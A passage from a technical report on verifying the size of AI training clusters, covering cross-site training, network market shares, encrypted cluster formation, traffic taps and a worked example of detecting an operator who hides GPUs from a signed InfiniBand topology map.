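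*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats large companies that link their own sites and volunteers who train over the internet as separate governance problems. The linked company sites matter more for a map of a known cluster. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft, Google and others are building interconnected data centres that each draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will first expand single sites to several gigawatts. The motive in both cases is a shortage of power rather than evasion, so a company could have an innocent reason to build everything it would need to split a run across sites.

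Two 4,608-GPU fabrics joined only by a 5-gigabit line would have counted as separate clusters under the executive order, but they might still be able to train one model together. A topology statement can support the claim that no InfiniBand link joins the two fabrics, but a verifier shouldn't infer from it that their work is separate.

### InfiniBand's share of AI clusters

No public count of large AI clusters by type of network appears to exist. The closest substitute is sales of switches for back-end networks, which connect AI chips to one another. *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), from the market research company Dell'Oro Group, reports that Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025.

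InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*, but Ethernet sales more than doubled and still made up about two-thirds of the total. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) links Ethernet's third-quarter growth to "scale-up" networks. These connect chips over short distances, as NVLink does, so that growth may not have come at InfiniBand's expense.

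InfiniBand's share of clusters could be higher or lower than its share of sales, because sales leave out switches that operators already own and one enormous cluster can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Still, the buyers are informative. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) quotes a Dell'Oro vice president who named Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as sources of Ethernet demand. Some of them, including Oracle, use both Ethernet and InfiniBand. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, says that many supercomputing laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand, but those are not an AI regulator's main concern.

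A rule that relied on signed InfiniBand maps would therefore cover perhaps a third of new spending on these networks, and an operator could avoid it by buying Ethernet. Reports signed by individual switches would transfer better to Ethernet, because Ethernet switches can already identify their neighbours through a standard discovery protocol and could sign lists of them without a subnet manager.

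### Encrypted cluster formation

Another approach is to control which accelerators can communicate with each other, whatever network connects them. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises a group of chips to communicate at full speed with each other and severely limits their bandwidth to anything else. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identities of its peers and will not connect to more than a set number of them, which only a regulator or similar authority can change. The fixed set makes it hard to replace broken chips. Its limit on outside bandwidth would also have to be very low, because the training runs above suggest that a few gigabits per second may be enough to combine several sets.

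Petrie and Aarne give a protocol for doing this with encryption. It relies on a "guarantee processor", a small secure computer that controls the encryption of everything that enters or leaves an accelerator:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in the declaration.
3. It asks an outside authority to approve them and receives a certificate and the recipients' public keys.
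4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. Each recipient decrypts the key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. The recipient uses the key to read the incoming data.

An accelerator outside the declaration could receive the packets but not read them. Because the identities belong to accelerators, the authority would get a list of GPUs and wouldn't have to infer their number from adapters. This would work whether the data crossed InfiniBand, Ethernet or a router. In a decentralised variant, the guarantee processors look up the public keys in a local table, which protects the data but gives the authority no list.

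The encryption itself is affordable. Petrie and Aarne assume 75 operations per byte, so encrypting all the NVLink traffic of an H100 would take this share of its computing power:

$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%$$

For PCIe traffic, the share is about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the work instead, and modern network cards commonly have them.

Replacing the hardware would take more time and work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace older ones in frontier development. Modified network cards could arrive sooner, but they would not cover NVLink connections, which can link as many as 72 GPUs in a rack. Large cloud companies would also have to change their own network hardware and their procedures for setting up clusters. Switches that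 use SHARP would need guarantee processors of their own to decrypt the data they combine.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which is efficient when it sends many of them the same data, but a single compromised recipient could read that sender's data or forge messages from it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could also act as a bridge, passing averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The operator would need to break only those few devices, and low-bandwidth training makes a low-capacity bridge more useful. The operator might not need a bridge if it can save a readable copy of the model on one cluster and load it on another, so the guarantee processors would have to control saved files too. Rival states would also face the earlier objection to mutually trusted chips.

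### Taps on the links that leave the site

The tapping device that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids that objection and could be added to existing data centres. It would sit just inside the point where the facility removes the encryption used on the internet. If another layer of encryption remains, the operator keeps the keys so that the verifier's facility can decrypt selected records later.

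For two clusters at different sites, the tap would record the exchange of model updates that an InfiniBand map misses. The operator would then have to account for that traffic. If the verifier picks *k* records at random and a fraction *p* of them are false, its chance of finding at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. Low-bandwidth training could involve a much smaller share of records. One 2-gigabyte update every 21 minutes averages about 12 megabits per second, or 0.012% of the traffic on a busy 100-gigabit link. If records were of equal size, the verifier would need about 24,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding part of one such stream of updates. This is feasible if each check takes little work and the verifier can spread the checks over months.

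Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a little for parts. Operating it could cost more, because the operator must store all the data the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. A 100-gigabit link in constant use would carry about a petabyte a day. Cankaya and colleagues consider the storage a negligible part of a data centre's costs, but their estimates are for sites that mainly serve chatbot customers. A company that openly trained one model across several sites would have to store far more.

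The device also needs testing. The researchers' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, but they cite related equipment that handles 100-gigabit links. They expect some hidden channels to remain in the tapped traffic.

A tap at the edge of the site wouldn't detect a connection between two clusters in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps for the internal network in later work. Baker and colleagues consider devices that intercept data between AI chips, and think operators could add some versions to existing hardware. The strongest versions would need redesigned components next to the chips. The verifier would also have to work out from the intercepted data whether the cluster had run only the declared work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

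## Checking a signed map: a worked example with 1,024 GPUs

A signed map covers only one subnet and depends on what the devices report, so a verifier has to combine it with other checks. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs is small enough to show how the checks work together and what kinds of cheating each would catch.

### The cluster and its statement

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists the parts for a cluster of this size: 128 servers with eight GPUs each, 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches. Every GPU has its own adapter port. Each switch has 64 ports, and a leaf switch uses half of them for servers and half for spines, with two cables to every spine. The other figures follow from these:

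| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links from servers to leaf switches | 128 × 8 | 1,024 |
| Links from leaf to spine switches | 32 × 16 × 2 | 1,024 |
| Switch ports | 48 × 64 | 3,072 |
| Switch ports in use | 1,024 + 2 × 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Addresses (LIDs) | 1,024 adapter ports + 48 switches | 1,072 |
| Forwarding entries | 1,072 × 48 | 51,456 |

Every switch port has a cable, so there is nowhere to attach a separate UFM server. NVIDIA solves this by removing one server, which leaves 127 servers and 1,016 GPUs, with four cables for UFM and four unused leaf ports. This example keeps all 128 servers and assumes that the subnet manager runs on one of them or on a switch. An embedded subnet manager on a QM9700 could manage this fabric, since 1,072 addresses are well below its limit. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a newer design for B300 servers that uses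 faster switches in two planes, so the totals would differ.

The whole statement would fit in an email. Its 2,048 link records take up about 135 kilobytes at the 66 bytes per record proposed earlier, and the forwarding entries add 51 kilobytes at one byte each. Counting the 1,072 device records and 48 forwarding tables, the statement has 3,168 records, and the operator can prove any one of them with 12 hashes.

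### The signature, the signer and the devices

The verifier first runs the signing protocol's checks on the signature, the nonce, the sweep number and the signer's measurements. These checks need only a computer. If any of them fails, the verifier has reason to reject the statement, though the cause may be innocent, such as a software update.

The verifier also needs to read the subnet manager's settings, because an operator can use them to hide equipment from approved code. One such setting is the static topology file. According to NVIDIA, when this file is in force, the subnet manager does not discover links missing from the file or include them in its model. NVIDIA's security guide also lists a "No-discover" option for marking links in the file.

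The operator could use the file to leave out one leaf switch's 32 links to the spines and still receive a validly signed map, with that switch missing. Those links would probably carry no ordinary traffic while the file was in force, so the operator would want it in force only during the sweep on which a statement is based. This is impractical if the signer produces a statement every few minutes. The verifier should still ask for the file and compare it with the design.

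The verifier next checks that the map contains 1,024 different adapter GUIDs, all of which should appear in the records of the company that assembled the racks. It can also collect certificates through the servers' management controllers, eight from each of 128 servers. If the adapters are ConnectX-7 cards, as is likely in a 400-gigabit cluster, the verifier should accept only the certificate chain in slot 0, because NVIDIA keeps its own chain there and lets customers install theirs in other slots. One certificate in NVIDIA's chain dates from the card's production and is stored in write-protected memory. The card generates the last certificates in the chain each time it starts, so the production certificate is the better one to register.

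Even a full set of 1,024 certificates would not be tied to the GUIDs in the map, and the 48 switch chips have no documented equivalent.

### Comparing the map with the design

The verifier can check the map against the design, under which every leaf switch should have 32 adapters and two cables to each spine, and every server should connect to eight different leaf switches. The verifier can also follow the signed routes between all 1,047,552 ordered pairs of adapter ports. Each route should pass through one switch if both ports are on the same leaf and three otherwise.

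NVIDIA makes several tools for this kind of comparison, intended for people who build and run clusters. NVIDIA's sample report from UFM's topology comparison lists three additional devices as "Critical" errors, for example "Unplanned node detected: r-hyp-sw01/U1". If the reference file had 31 leaf switches and the fabric had 32, the differences would be one switch, 32 adapters and 64 links.

However, the operator controls the reference, and NVIDIA says UFM adopts the current topology as the reference by default when it starts. The comparison report for the static topology file is meant for spotting replaced adapters. It is even less useful to a verifier because it omits new devices and links.

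NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool collects more detail. Programs on the switches, and optionally on the servers, check their links every ten seconds and report any change to a central server, or send a routine report every ten minutes. According to NVIDIA, the tool can identify faults such as a cable to the wrong device, a cable to the wrong port and an extra cable not in the plan. An installer can use these reports to find a swapped cable among 2,048 without tracing each one.

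The operator controls this tool too. In NVIDIA's instructions, an administrator loads the plan, enters the device passwords, installs the programs and starts the test. The administrator can exclude devices from the test, and the results are available as a text file that anyone could edit. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* (2026) describes a newer workflow that compares each device's neighbours with the intended cabling in Nautobot, a network inventory database. NVIDIA calls the workflow experimental and advises using it only in test or pilot environments.

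A verifier should run the comparison itself, using the signed map and its own copy of the design. During a visit, an inspector could also rescan the fabric with ibdiagnet, a diagnostic program that compares the discovered fabric with a topology file and logs any mismatch (NVIDIA, *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation v2.24.0*, 2025). The inspector might need the operator's management keys, which ibdiagnet can load from OpenSM's cache directory (NVIDIA, *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.9.0*).

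Even an independent comparison of the map with the declared design fails if the design is false. An operator can omit a leaf switch from both, and they will still match.

### Counting the ports

Suppose the operator declares 992 GPUs and hides one leaf switch with the 32 adapters connected to it. The false map contains 47 switches and 1,984 links. To check it, the verifier can use a rule that holds for any fabric:

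$$\text{switch ports} = \text{server links} + 2 \times \text{links between switches} + \text{unconnected ports}$$

The 47 switches have 3,008 ports. The 992 server links use one switch port each and the 992 links between switches use two each, for a total of 2,976, so 32 ports must be unconnected. All 32 are on spine switches, two on each, because the hidden leaf's cables end there.

The operator can't explain these ports by listing false neighbours, because the 31 declared leaf switches have no free ports to connect to them, and listing adapters instead would raise the declared number of GPUs. The operator therefore has to report the ports as down. On an unprotected server, an administrator could do this by editing the map. If the signer is protected and correctly configured, the operator would need doctored firmware on all 16 spines.

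Unconnected ports can have an honest explanation. An operator that really had 124 servers would also have 992 GPUs, and its map would have the same number of unconnected ports, but in different places:

| | Full cluster | Hidden leaf switch | Honest cluster of 124 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the map | 1,024 | 992 | 992 |
| Switches in the map | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| Server links | 1,024 | 992 | 992 |
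| Links between switches | 1,024 | 992 | 1,024 |
| Unconnected ports | 0 | 32, on the spines | 32, on leaf switches |

The last column follows NVIDIA's advice to install all the leaf switches and their cables to the spines, even when a cluster has fewer servers than planned. Unused spine ports are therefore a reason to ask questions, although a leaf switch removed for repair would also leave spine ports unused.

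The servers' wiring would also look strange. In NVIDIA's design, each server's eight ports go to eight different leaf switches, so hiding one leaf removes one adapter from each of 32 servers. The map would then show 96 servers with eight adapters and 32 with seven. The operator could rewire that block so that the hidden leaf served four complete servers, but the other 28 would have to share seven leaf switches. Each would then need two connections to the same leaf, contrary to the design.

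An inspector can find out whether there is a hidden switch by looking at the 32 unused spine ports. A QM9700 has 32 connectors for its 64 ports, so if the two unused ports on each spine share a connector, there are only 16 connectors to check. A cable in any of them needs an explanation, and following it would lead to the hidden switch.

The operator could unplug the cables before the visit. The chain of statements wouldn't show this, because it already lists those ports as down. The visit therefore has to come at short notice, or the inspector has to seal the empty ports and check the seals later. Status codes like those in the Cable Validation Tool would also help. The tool distinguishes a port with nothing plugged in from one that has a transceiver (the plug that converts between electrical and optical signals) but receives no signal, and from one that an administrator has disabled. Thirty-two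 transceivers in ports that the operator says it doesn't use would be suspicious, since transceivers cost money.

In a sample listing from NVIDIA, each QM9700 reports 65 ports, although the model has 64. The extra one is probably an internal port for SHARP. A verifier that relied on the reported number would expect 3,120 ports in the full cluster and look for 48 cables that don't exist, which could cause a false alarm.

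Port counting works because any InfiniBand cable from declared to hidden equipment must end at a port on a declared device. It fails if that device misreports what is at the other end. For example, a switch that reports itself as an adapter occupies one port and has a plausible entry in the map, so the totals still agree. The verifier needs device signatures to find it, or has to check that cable.

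### Choosing cables at random

Physical checks of randomly chosen links can find false entries of this kind. Suppose 32 of the 2,048 link records are false, and an inspector checks 200 different records. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{31} \frac{1{,}848 - i}{2{,}048 - i} \approx 96.4\%$$

Each fraction is the chance that another false record falls among the 1,848 the inspector does not check. If only one record were false, the inspector would have just under a 10% chance of finding it.

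Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they choose which containers to measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses an approximation that is easier to calculate. For *N* records, of which *d* are false, and an acceptable chance *β* of missing them all, the sample size is:

$$n \approx N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

For a 95% chance of detection, the IAEA's approximate formula gives 184 checks, while the exact formula gives 182. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is at most three lower than the IAEA's in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

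Two hundred checks are manageable, since they would take one inspector about 17 hours at an assumed five minutes per cable. The inspector could follow each cable by hand or, with the operator's agreement, unplug it briefly and see whether the right link disappears from the next statement. Unplugging is quicker, but it might interrupt a training run and would not reveal a hidden box in the middle of the cable.

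The inspector can save effort by considering where false records are likely to be. If the operator moved four servers to another site but left their 32 links in the map, checking 100 random server links would have about a 96% chance of finding one of them. But this would take the inspector to about 72 of the 128 servers, and counting all the servers would be easier. If the 32 false links were instead on one leaf switch, one per server, checking every adapter in 11 random servers would give the same chance.

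*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI chips. In each monitoring period, a verifier inspects a random sample of chips large enough that it would probably include one with evidence of a forbidden training run. The paper estimates that an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 operations or more. It also suggests that an international verifier could sample all operators' chips as if they belonged to one operator.

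None of this reveals the hidden leaf switch. Its 64 links are missing from the map, so an inspector who chooses from the list cannot pick one. All 1,984 listed links are real, and the operator would pass even if the inspector checked every one.

To find an omission, the inspector has to choose what to check from something the operator did not write. If the inspector picked 100 of the 2,048 physical cables at random and asked for the record of each, the chance of finding at least one of the 64 unlisted cables would be about 96%. This requires access to every room where cables might run. Looking at the 32 supposedly empty ports is far easier, but it works only if the operator hasn't unplugged the cables from them.

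Other physical checks can support the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the chips' unique identifiers and comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should need. Checking identifiers would help here, because an inspector who opened the right server would find an undeclared GPU. Comparing power use would be a weak test, because 32 extra GPUs add only about 3% to the consumption of 992, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that increase.

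Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. He also cites Brundage and colleagues' framework for AI audits. Its highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring. The checks in this example are less demanding, but the strongest signers would still need hardware and firmware that nobody sells.

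### What would catch each falsification

The table below compares five places to put the signer. The measured server has a fixed software image and a key that only approved software can use. The third option is partly hypothetical, because the newer switches for which NVIDIA documents boot measurements appear to have no supported subnet manager. The fourth adds measurements of the subnet manager and a key that only it can use. In the fifth, every adapter and switch also signs its identity, firmware measurements and port list, which would require new firmware.

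A simulated fabric is a realistic threat at this scale. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) describes how HPE ran the unmodified management software for its Slingshot network on a simulation and confirmed that the software could manage 5,600 switches. Simulating 48 InfiniBand switches should be much easier.

Ethernet needs a separate inspection in every case because its cables would not appear in the InfiniBand map. For 127 servers with B200 GPUs, NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 254 Ethernet cables at 200 gigabits per second, two for each server. An inspector would have to find an undeclared link among them.

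| Falsification | Plain server | Measured server | Switch with today's boot measurements | Switch with a measured subnet manager | Measured subnet manager and device signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited map | Port and cable checks on site | Restricted key | Port and cable checks on site | Restricted key | Restricted key |
| Old map replayed | Nonce; site checks if the operator signs the old records again | Nonce and sweep number | Nonce; site checks if the operator signs the old records again | Nonce and sweep number | Nonce and sweep number |
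| Simulated fabric | Port and cable checks on site | Fixed image if the simulator is on the server; site checks if it is beyond the adapter | Port and cable checks on site | Fixed image if the simulator is on the switch; site checks if it is beyond the switch | Missing device signatures; site checks if the decoy uses genuine devices |
| False GUID | Inspection of the adapter against factory records | Inspection of the adapter against factory records | Inspection of the adapter against factory records | Inspection of the adapter against factory records | Adapter's signature |
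| Port falsely reported down | Looking at the port | Looking at the port | Looking at the port | Looking at the port | Signed measurement of the switch's firmware |
| Separate Ethernet link | Inspection of Ethernet cables | Inspection of Ethernet cables | Inspection of Ethernet cables | Inspection of Ethernet cables | Inspection of Ethernet cables |
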